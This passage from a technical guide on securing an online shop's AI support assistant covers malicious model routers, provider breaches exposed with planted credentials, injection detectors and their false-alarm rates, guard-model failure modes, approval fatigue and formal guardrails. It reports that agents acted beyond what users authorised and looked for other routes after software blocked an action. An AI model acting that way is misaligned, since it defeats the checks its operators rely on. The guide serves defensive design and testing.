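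Automatic selection also makes test results less useful. Leong found that a forged record that always works on one model may never work on another. If the shop tests its assistant on a strong model and the selector sends some tickets to a weak one, the tests don't cover those tickets. A planted review might also influence the choice of model, since the selector reads it.

Forwarding can cause a milder version of this problem. When a provider goes down, the router may switch to another company that runs the same model but handles data differently. The shop's list of permitted models should therefore name the provider as well as the model.

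### What a gateway can enforce

All the shop's model traffic passes through its gateway, so the gateway is a good place to enforce rules about that traffic, but not rules about customers and orders.

| Rule | What the decision depends on | Can the gateway enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shop's server may use the models | The caller's key | Yes |
| Model costs stay under €200 a day | A running total | Yes |
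| Requests name only approved models and providers | The request and a list | Yes, though a dishonest router could ignore the names |
| The shop keeps a record of every request | The traffic itself | Yes, but the log then needs protection too |
| Customers can read only their own tickets | The logged-in account and the ticket's owner | No |
| Refunds stay within the shop's limits | The order, its price and earlier refunds | No |

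Budgets need some care because nobody knows what a reply will cost until the model has finished it. If the gateway only adds up completed requests, a burst of simultaneous ones can overshoot the limit. It can avoid this by reserving the highest possible cost in advance. Let $n_{\text{in}}$ be the number of tokens in the context, $n_{\text{max}}$ the longest reply allowed, $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token, and $B$ what remains of the budget after earlier reservations. The gateway admits a request only if

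$$c_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}}\, n_{\text{max}} \le B$$

and releases the unused part when the reply arrives. At €2 per million input tokens and €10 per million output tokens, a context of 20,000 tokens with a reply of at most 2,000 would reserve six cents.

The last two rows of the table are harder to fix. The server could attach the customer's account number to each request, and the gateway could use it to apply a limit per customer. But to check whether a refund is allowed, the gateway would also have to query the order database and repeat the refund service's checks, so the shop would have to keep two copies of the refund rules consistent.

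### Cheap routers that altered tool calls

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers for misbehavior. They bought 28 from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and on Shopify-hosted storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen routers touched AWS (Amazon's cloud service) keys that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. These groups may overlap, so adding the numbers together could count some routers more than once.

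About 2% of the routers altered replies, but that figure applies only to the places where the researchers found them. People who buy model access from an anonymous marketplace seller probably do so for the price, and such a seller has little reputation to lose. The study didn't sample established companies with contracts and business customers, so it provides no rate for them. It also provides little evidence on whether paid routers are safer. Even if the 28 paid routers were a random sample, finding one bad router would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to 18%.

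The counts may also be too low. Two of the routers attacked only under certain conditions, and the tests may have missed others like them.

Even an honest router can pass its customers' traffic to strangers if it gets its capacity from a stolen key or a badly secured relay. In two further experiments, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key and set up poorly secured decoys to see who would use them. People used the leaked key to generate 100 million tokens of answers. Traffic through the decoys came to two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that carries out actions without asking.

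The harm an altered reply does depends on the software that acts on it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) with replies containing 400 different malicious insertions. Without added protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks, even the crudest, which replaced the provider's whole reply. A list of permitted commands and a review by a second model both helped, but neither stopped every attack.

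The model's resistance to attack doesn't help here, because a router can change a correct answer after the model produces it. The shop's refund service limits what a forged call can do, but a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's machine, with the developer's permissions, may have no similar safeguard.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The routers in that study were mostly obscure, but *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of widely used AI services. Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent nearly two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web address and unique AWS keys that opened only empty accounts. If anyone used a key, the team could tell which prompt it came from and which route that prompt had taken.

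Attackers had broken into at least three providers, the earliest by mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to create their own users. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

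*Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) points out that some of the stolen keys came from requests the provider had refused before any model ran. The thieves were therefore collecting data at the provider's front end. Like the shop's gateway, a provider's front-end software reads requests in plaintext.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace sends requests to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the resellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. They tried the planted logins on the researchers' test servers one at a time.

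A login with a planted key is stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a planted web address. Nobody has a good reason to log in with a key from someone else's prompt, but a provider might open a web address for a harmless reason, such as a security scan, and Dragos also recorded large US providers opening planted addresses. Neither kind of bait can detect a thief who reads prompts but never uses it, so there may have been more than three breaches.

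#### OpenRouter's response

Three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers from its service. OpenRouter also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Dragos had flagged some of these providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and stated that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

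That statement is consistent with the evidence, but it offers customers limited comfort, because OpenRouter's promise not to store prompts covers only its own machines and the thefts happened further downstream. The company is now adapting Dragos's method to run its own regular checks. It is also checking network paths to find out whether any providers pass requests on to other companies. If any do, a customer who chose a provider by name may have been sending data to a company they didn't know about.

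By 1 December, OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers it removed, but it links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing. One of its coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the samples, and an intruder downloaded them, including five of the credentials the researchers had planted.

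### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing a request. Dragos found ZDR requests among the stolen data in two of the three breaches. Constantin quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

Even a provider that keeps the promise has to hold each request in memory while the model answers it, and an intruder can copy it then. ZDR protects older requests. Suppose a provider keeps requests for $s$ days and an intruder has access for $d$ days. The intruder can then take about

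$$s + d$$

days' worth of requests. With storage for 30 days and an intrusion lasting three, that is 33 days' worth. With ZDR it is three. That is a large reduction and a good reason to ask for ZDR, but it doesn't make it safe to send a password.

A provider may also fail to apply the setting. Dragos found that one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". Dragos did not name the lab. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, said in a notice responding to OpenRouter's report that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, including ZDR ones, logged them and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, deleted the recorded addresses and found no sign of other content leaking.

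A web address can itself be a secret. If a customer pasted a one-time sign-in link into the shop's chat, a scanner that opened the link might use it up or log itself in.

ZDR also has to be switched on. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains that developers can set one option to restrict a request to ZDR endpoints and another to exclude providers that may store data. By default, the second option allows those providers. Opting out of training excludes only providers that train on customers' data, so a provider that stores prompts for other purposes can still receive them. The shop should have its gateway set both options on every request so that programmers don't have to remember them.

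### When the gateway's own software is malicious

An operator that runs its own gateway can still be exposed through the software it installs. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of the open-source gateway LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) appeared on PyPI, the site from which most Python programs get their packages. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that they collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It describes LiteLLM as the dominant open-source router, with more than 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, another distribution site. That figure includes repeat downloads and doesn't show how many organisations installed the malicious versions.

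A gateway is an attractive target for this kind of attack because it holds keys by design. A good contract with a router or provider wouldn't have helped, since the malicious code ran on the operator's own machines.

Pinning the package version, as with a locally run tool, would have kept both releases out unless somebody chose to upgrade. Waiting a few days before installing new versions also helps, because other people may find the problem first, but it delays security fixes. The shop can limit the damage by running the gateway on a machine that can connect only to the router and the shop's own server. Malicious code there could still read the router's key, but it would have trouble sending the key to an outsider. The machine should hold no other credentials, especially not the payment system's key, which a credential broker can keep elsewhere.

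### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to drop the router and contract directly with a provider. For sensitive material, Dragos similarly advises choosing providers deliberately, dealing with them directly and avoiding reseller marketplaces. The shop would lose the router's single bill and automatic switching, but it could recover most of the switching by contracting with two providers and having its own gateway switch when one fails.

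Using fewer providers also makes each one easier to check and a breach less likely. Suppose each provider independently has a 2% chance of a breach in a year. If a router spreads the shop's tickets across ten of them, the chance of at least one breach is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Each breach would expose only about a tenth of the traffic, so the expected loss is the same as with one provider. But the shop is about nine times as likely to have to write to customers about a leak, and it has ten sets of data policies to read instead of one.

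Giving the live assistant, the test system and each developer a different key takes little effort, and it lets the shop cancel one key without stopping the others and tell from the bill which one a thief is using. Each key needs its own spending cap. Separate keys don't stop a router from reading or changing anything sent through it.

Providers could also sign their replies so that the shop could detect changes. Liu and colleagues found no provider that enforces this kind of cryptographic protection between the customer and the model. The signature would have to cover both the request and the reply, or a router could alter the request and return a genuine signed answer to the altered version. Agents also often receive replies piece by piece and may act on an early piece before a signature sent at the end arrives. Even with signatures, a router could still read every request and reply.

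| Remedy | Can the router read tickets? | Can it change tool calls unnoticed? | Does it help if attackers break into the provider? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | No router | No router | No | Separate contracts and less choice |
| Separate, capped keys | Yes | Yes | No | More keys to manage |
| Provider-signed replies | Yes | No, if the signature covers request and reply | No | Providers have to offer them |
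| Router in an attested enclave | Only sizes, timing and similar details | No | No | The router has to adopt it, and customers have to check it |
| Model in an attested enclave | No, if encryption reaches the enclave | No, on the same condition | Yes, for data inside the enclave | Fewer models to choose from |
| Running an open model in-house | No router | No router | No outside provider | Hardware, staff and usually a weaker model |

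For the last option, the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that, for most teams, this option makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

### Sealing the router: AEGIS

A company that needs a router's flexibility could ask for one that cannot read its traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents one such design, AEGIS, which runs the part of the router that handles plaintext inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The rest of the router runs on an ordinary computer, the host, which the design treats as hostile.

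An enclave is useful only if the customer can find out what is running in it. The hardware therefore computes a measurement, a hash of the exact program it has loaded, and signs a statement containing it. This is called attestation. If the shop's router used AEGIS, the process would be:

1. **Publish.** The router's company publishes the enclave's source code, the instructions for building it and the resulting measurement. It signs these and enters them in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
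2. **Audit.** The shop reads the code, or has someone else do so, builds it and confirms that the result has the published measurement $m^*$. It saves that value.
3. **Challenge.** At the start of a session, a small program on the shop's side, called a sidecar, sends the enclave a fresh random number $n$.
4. **Attest.** The enclave returns a statement, signed by the hardware, that contains its measurement $m$, a random number $n'$ and a hash $h$ of the certificate that identifies its encrypted connection.
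5. **Verify.** The sidecar checks the signature and then requires all three of these to hold:

$$m = m^*, \qquad n' = n, \qquad h = H(\text{certificate})$$

6. **Send.** Only now does the sidecar release the ticket, over that same connection.
7. **Choose a route.** The enclave asks the host which provider account to use. The host answers with a name and the account's key. The enclave looks the name up in its own fixed list of addresses, so the host can't redirect the ticket to a server of its choosing.
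8. **Relay.** The enclave sends the request to the provider unchanged and returns the reply unchanged. The host gets the token counts for billing.

The first condition rules out a modified program, the second a statement recorded earlier, and the third a genuine statement from an enclave at the other end of a different connection. The customer also needs to verify the gateway before sending the request. Some existing enclave gateways allow verification only afterwards, when a dishonest gateway would already have the request.

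The trusted relay is 851 lines long, so one person can reasonably read it all, which was Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor. The paper also tested whether coding agents could do the audit. Codex found eight of ten planted flaws, Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. That is encouraging, but finding ten planted flaws in a small program doesn't show that an agent would find a subtle one written to escape notice.

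The delay AEGIS adds is a minor drawback. For a small request, the median is 5.7 milliseconds, 3.7 of which the same relay would add without an enclave. Setting up a session takes another 12 milliseconds. Large requests take longer, at 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four, but the real model calls in the tests took about a second. In those tests, all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues define succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

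#### What AEGIS leaves exposed

AEGIS still exposes to the host the size and timing of every message, the provider, the account, the token counts and the key the customer uses with the router. When a reply arrives piece by piece, the sizes of the encrypted pieces can reveal the length of each token, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such lengths. The router's company is well placed to reconstruct text this way because it handles all the traffic and can generate training examples with its own accounts. Padding the pieces to a uniform size inside the enclave would help, but AEGIS doesn't yet do so.

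The host can also refuse service or choose a different approved provider. The design assumes the hardware is sound, although researchers have broken the protections of some other enclaves. Its proofs also assume that the relay forwards data faithfully, an assumption that depends on reading and testing the code.

The provider still receives the ticket in plaintext, and AEGIS assumes the provider is honest. AEGIS would have blocked the tampering Liu and colleagues found, but none of the three break-ins Dragos found, because those happened beyond the router. The shop can't add AEGIS to somebody else's router. It can only refuse to use routers that don't offer AEGIS or something similar, which at present would leave few to choose from.

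### Choosing a route for each job

The shop uses models for support tickets, and its marketing staff also use one to draft product descriptions from manufacturers' public specifications. A router is fine for that job because the company that runs it would learn nothing secret by copying the text, and an employee reads each description before it goes on the website.

Support tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, and the replies can trigger payments. The shop therefore signs ZDR contracts with two providers for these tickets and uses its own gateway to switch between them. One fewer company can then read every ticket, and a forged refund call would have to come from one of the two providers or from the shop's own systems. In exchange, the shop has to maintain a second integration and has fewer models to choose from.

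The gateway enforces the split. It has one key for the router and one for each provider, and the support server's credential doesn't work for the router. If a programmer later points the assistant at a cheaper model on the router, the gateway refuses the request.

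## Adding filters, guard models and human approval

The shop's gateway can test exactly whether a credential is valid for a route. The shop can add filters, guard models and human approval to try to stop things it can't test for exactly, such as a planted instruction in a product review or a reply that could get a customer hurt.

### Rules and estimates

A fixed-rule safeguard checks facts that the operator can define exactly, such as whether a tool call has the right format, whether a link leads to a blocked address, or whether today's refunds total less than €1,000. A programmer can work out in advance what the safeguard will do for any input.

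An estimating safeguard judges how likely a text or an action is to be harmful. It may be a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, or a guard model, a language model that checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions. Typically it gives an input $x$ a score $s(x)$, and software blocks the input if

$$s(x) \ge \tau$$

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ catches more attacks but also stops more harmless messages. The comparison with $\tau$ is exact, but the score is only an estimate, and an attacker who writes $x$ can keep rewording it until the score drops below $\tau$. Like the main model's own training, a safeguard that relies on an estimate therefore makes harm rarer but doesn't rule it out.

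Fixed rules can fail too. A list of blocked addresses won't include one that an attacker registered this morning. But the shop knows exactly what the list guarantees, and the wording of a message can't change what it guarantees.

### What a safeguard can see from each position

| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Fixed rule | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | One message, document or tool result | What the model will do with it | Maximum length, permitted file types | Injection detector |
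| On the model's output | The reply, often with the conversation | Whether the reply is true | Links only to the shop's own pages | Classifier for dangerous advice |
| Before an action | The proposed call and the operator's records | Why the model proposed it | Refund limits | Guard model that judges whether the user asked for this |
| At the provider | The prompt and reply of each request | The shop's accounts, orders and rules | Usage limits | Classifiers for harmful content |

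An output filter may also act too late. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that when the service streams a reply, it keeps sending text until it detects harmful content, so the customer may already have read some of that content.

Giving a safeguard less information can make it harder to manipulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing its decisions and keeps text planted in a web page from reaching it directly. But if the agent cancels job "abc123", the guard model can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

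### Why a good filter raises mostly false alarms

Suppose the shop receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It raises 95 true alarms and $999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999$ false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

If the filter blocks whatever it flags, the shop turns away about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks. If staff spend two minutes reviewing each alarm, reviewing them all takes 336 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

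Small tests can't establish a rate that low. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), guard models with at least three billion parameters raised no false alarms on 150 harmless queries. The 95% confidence interval still extends to 2.4%, which would mean 24,000 false alarms at the shop.

The shop can also make each false alarm less disruptive. Anthropic's product scans what its coding agent reads, and when something looks like an injection, it keeps the text but adds a warning to the context. After an alarm, the shop could switch off the refund tool for that conversation and still answer the customer's question.

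### How guard models performed in 2026

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 injection detectors on the kind of text an agent's tools return. One set of tests simulated a shop and an airline, with attacks placed in the product names that marketplace sellers write. Another used AgentDojo. The table shows how many clean results each detector flagged at its default threshold, and how many attacks it caught when Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of clean results.

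| Detector | Clean shop and airline results flagged | Attacks caught, shop | Attacks caught, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 90.8% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 15.2% | 72.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.5% |

False alarms quickly stop an agent from working, because one task produces several tool results and a false alarm on any of them can interrupt it. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the clean AgentDojo tool results, which would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence.

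PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, an older benchmark, but its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu's search for exact copies found none of the test attacks among them. A published score is therefore of little use to an operator unless the test resembles the operator's own traffic. Liu used fixed attacks, so an attacker who studies a detector should get past it more often than these attacks did.

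Long documents cause other errors. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost no clean tool results in Liu's tests, but *LongPIBench* (2026) found that it flagged 75% of clean inputs in a paper-reviewing task. Several other detectors flagged either every document or none.

A detector can also flag harmless prompts because of their subject matter. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a detector that scored above 0.98 on a standard measure of accuracy, yet flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke errors, so the detector should make fewer errors on ordinary traffic, but it might still flag a customer asking why her password stopped working.

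Larger models don't solve the problem. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly used injections found on real websites and paired each attacked page with a clean copy. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but its scores imply that it missed about a fifth of the attacks. The researchers' own small detector did better than both on HTML pages, with 1.35% false alarms, though it had trained on other pages from the same collection. Some models correctly identified injections when asked to look for them but followed the same injections at other times, so a model's skill as a detector doesn't show how it will behave as an agent.

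### Two filters with the same blind spot

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss an attack only $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of the time. In general, if each misses a share $m$ and the misses have correlation $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m = 5\%$ and a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% of attacks get past both filters, ten times as many as if their misses were independent. If the filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing. An attacker who finds an input that gets past both can also keep sending it, as with Leong's forged records.

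Liu found a blind spot of this kind for injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task instead of, say, a payment. PIGuard caught 93% of these in BIPIA, but it had been trained on BIPIA's inputs. The next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach caught at most 20%. Combining several of them would still leave most of these attacks undetected.

False alarms also add up. If either of two filters can block a request, and each wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, together they may wrongly flag nearly 2%. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Anthropic's guard model requires two checks to agree before it blocks an action. The quick first check flagged 8.5% of employees' ordinary actions, and a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of missed "overeager" actions, where the agent goes beyond what the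 user authorised, rose from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. For example, an injection detector reads a review's wording, while the refund service reads the order database, so a cleverly worded review affects only the detector.

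### Which layer stopped the attack

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded the traffic between agents and their models to find out where attacks failed. The attacker was another agent with a valid login that could send tasks to the target, and the aim was to get a program onto the target's machine and extract files. Han ran 900 attacks on combinations of three agent programs and five Chinese models:

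| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 50% |
| The model started and then stopped | 14% |
| The agent's software blocked it | 9% |
| The attack succeeded | 27% |

The 9% understates the software's effect, because the software mattered only in the 325 runs where the model had complied with the whole attack. It stopped 82 of those, or 25%. With one pairing of program and model, the model complied in all 20 runs of one attack, and the software stopped them all.

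After the software refused an action, models often tried another way to get the same result. A check therefore has to cover every route to an action, which is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. Han designed the attacks to produce a mix of outcomes, so 27% isn't an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

### When the safeguard itself fails

A safeguard can crash, run out of capacity or take too long. It "fails open" if the request then goes ahead unchecked and "fails closed" if the request stops.

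Products have different defaults for when a filter can't check a request. If Microsoft's filter is down or late, the request completes without filtering, and the response contains an error that the operator's code has to look for. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* rejects the request by default and offers failing open as an option. MuleSoft, which sells gateway software, does the same when a check by Amazon's filter takes longer than five seconds. LiteLLM blocks attachments that it can't pass to Google's filter, unless the operator tells it to let them through.

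Operators may never deliberately choose what happens when a guard model fails. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) warns that teams often give guard models too little capacity, so the guard is the first part to fail under heavy traffic. Software can also misread the guard's answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* describes a guard model whose answers were sometimes cut off before the verdict. The software treated those answers as "harmless" verdicts, and because this happened mainly on attacks, the detection rate fell to 55%.

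Suppose the shop's filter is unavailable for 0.1% of its million requests. Failing closed would turn away 1,000 of them. If the outages were random, failing open would expose the shop to an attack only once in ten such periods on average. But someone who can overload the filter can create an outage and attack during it. The shop can choose separately for each job:

- If the check for rude replies fails, the message goes out.
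- If the injection detector fails, the assistant answers without the refund tool.
- If the refund service can't check its rules, it pays nothing.

### A guardrail with a proof

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, propose replacing guard models with logic for the actions that matter most. The agent must express each action in a fixed format, such as a transfer with an amount. Ordinary code translates the action $j$ into a logical statement $T(j)$. An SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, then checks whether the current state $s$, the action and the safety rules $\Phi$ can all hold together:

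$$s \land T(j) \land \Phi$$

The software blocks a proposed action if it contradicts the rules. For example, if the rules cap total transfers at 500 and the agent has already sent 480, the software blocks a transfer of another 30 because it would bring the total to 510.

The proof that no sequence of actions breaks the rules is by induction. The starting state obeys them. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and a permitted one leads to another state that obeys them. This holds however the model behaves, but it requires four assumptions:

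- The starting state is safe.
- The translation captures everything the action does, with no side effects left out.
- The agent can't change the rules or the recorded state.
- Every action goes through the check.

The translation must also specify every value that the rules mention. Otherwise the solver could fill in a missing value with a harmless one, even though the real action would do something else.

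In a simulated payment task with five models, the system blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate transfers. A rule checker that kept no running total let through many transfers that had been split into smaller payments, and a guard model's accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%. The system's solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for the guard model. These were small demonstrations. The running totals in the shop's refund service would also stop the same split payments.

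The system is a fixed-rule safeguard with a general way of checking rules. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it proves only that actions obey the written rules, and they recommend it for enforcing clear, non-negotiable limits. The shop couldn't use it to judge whether advice about a broken kettle is dangerous.

### What an approver needs to see

A member of staff decides on refunds above €50, and can only decide well if the screen shows enough information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the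 files.

If the model wrote the shop's approval screen, a planted instruction could make it describe a €120 refund as €12. The refund service has to build the screen itself, from the call it will carry out:

1. It runs its usual checks and stores the proposed call under a number.
2. It shows the order, the amount, the destination of the money and any earlier refunds, all taken from the stored call and the shop's records. The customer's account of the damage appears separately, marked as her words.
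3. The employee approves or refuses that numbered call.
4. The service checks the limits again and pays exactly what it stored, once. Any change needs a new approval.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action a person approves can differ from the one that software executes. Step 4 addresses this problem. The paper also points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a €60 refund looks reasonable if the screen doesn't show that the customer received one yesterday for the same scratch.

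*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends showing how easily the action could be undone and making the agent pause if nobody answers. At the shop, a request should stay unpaid if nobody responds to it.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts may stop reading them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

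Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's guard model blocked 89% of the same commands.

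The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, 5% is very low for a clearly dangerous command.

The experiment also shows that a tired reviewer adds little to an automatic check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the guard model missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the guard model's.

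The guard model also has limits. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which 81% of the risky actions got through. Many of those were file edits, which Anthropic's design never sends to the guard model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents working under such rules carried out 148 actions that went too far, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted.

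The most promising remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that Anthropic found that running commands in a sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans. At the shop, fixed rules settle nearly all refunds, so staff have time to read the few that remain.

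### What the provider supplies and what the operator must do

Microsoft applies content filters and other safeguards by default to nearly all the OpenAI models it hosts. These save an operator a lot of work, but Microsoft doesn't know which customer owns an order at the shop.

| Matter | What a provider may supply | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Classifiers for prompts and replies | Choosing the settings and testing them on its own traffic |
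| Injection | Detectors, sometimes optional | Marking which text comes from documents |
| Filter outages | An error in the response | Checking for it and deciding what happens next |
| Misuse | Monitoring for breaches of the provider's terms | Limits per account and an investigation of alarms |
| Permissions | None for the operator's own records | All checks on customers, orders and payments |
| Approval | Perhaps a prompt in a finished product | Accurate screens and staff with time to read them |

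Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages and tells customers to do their own testing. Polish isn't one of the eight, so a shop with Polish customers would need to test the filters itself. Microsoft's detector for indirect attacks works only if the operator marks where each document starts and ends.

### Where nobody can write an exact rule

Suppose the customer asks whether she can replace the kettle's heating element herself. A dangerous answer may use nearly the same words as a safe one but leave out an essential step. The main harm categories in Microsoft's filter are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it may not catch bad electrical advice.

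The shop can combine several imperfect safeguards here. The system prompt tells the model to refer repairs to a professional. A classifier checks each reply for repair instructions, and if it flags a reply, the server instead sends a standard answer that a qualified person wrote. Staff read a sample of the replies that got through and use the mistakes they find to improve the classifier.

Suppose the shop gets 2,000 repair questions a year and the model answers 1% of them dangerously. If the classifier catches 90% of those 20 answers, two reach customers. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980, 99 customers get the standard answer instead of a more specific one. Preventing 18 dangerous replies is worth that inconvenience, and no exact rule was available to do better. The estimate of two assumes that the classifier detects dangers the model missed, which is less likely if both are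 versions of the same model.

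## Testing whether the boundaries hold

The shop can only estimate how many dangerous repair answers reach its customers. It can test its exact rules much more strictly by replacing the model with a program that outputs any tool call an attacker could want. The server, the refund service and the email service run as usual, with test accounts and a test payment system. If the program can break a property the shop has promised, the shop was relying on the model to enforce it.

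*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent does, and requires that the agent still be unable to read data outside its user's rights. It argues that trials of the agent's behaviour can't establish this, because passing them puts a limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that failure is impossible.

### Four properties for the shop's assistant

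| Property | What the hostile program does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No session reads or changes another customer's order | Logs in as customer A and calls every tool with customer B's order and ticket numbers | Any of B's data in a reply, or any change to B's records |
| Refunds without staff approval stay within €50 per order, €100 per account in 30 days and €1,000 a day | Splits large claims, sends several at once and repeats them after a simulated payment failure | A total in the test payment system above a limit |
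| No context contains a credential | Calls every tool, sometimes with malformed arguments that cause errors | A planted test key in any context that the gateway recorded |
| No data goes to an unapproved address | Puts the testers' own web and email addresses in every field that accepts text | Any request or email that reaches the testers' server |

For the last property, the testers also have to open each reply in a browser, in case it loads an image from outside.

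Testers can cover the possible tool calls far better than the possible messages to a model. The refund tool has two fields, order and amount. The order can be the customer's own, someone else's or nonexistent. The amount can be negative, zero, €38, exactly €50, €50.01 or more than the order's price. The account can have no earlier refunds, some, or as many as the limits allow. That makes $3 \times 6 \times 3 = 54$ cases, which a computer can run in seconds. Timing is harder to cover. Two simultaneous claims might get past a limit only once in a thousand tries, so testers should repeat that case many times and read the code that updates the totals.

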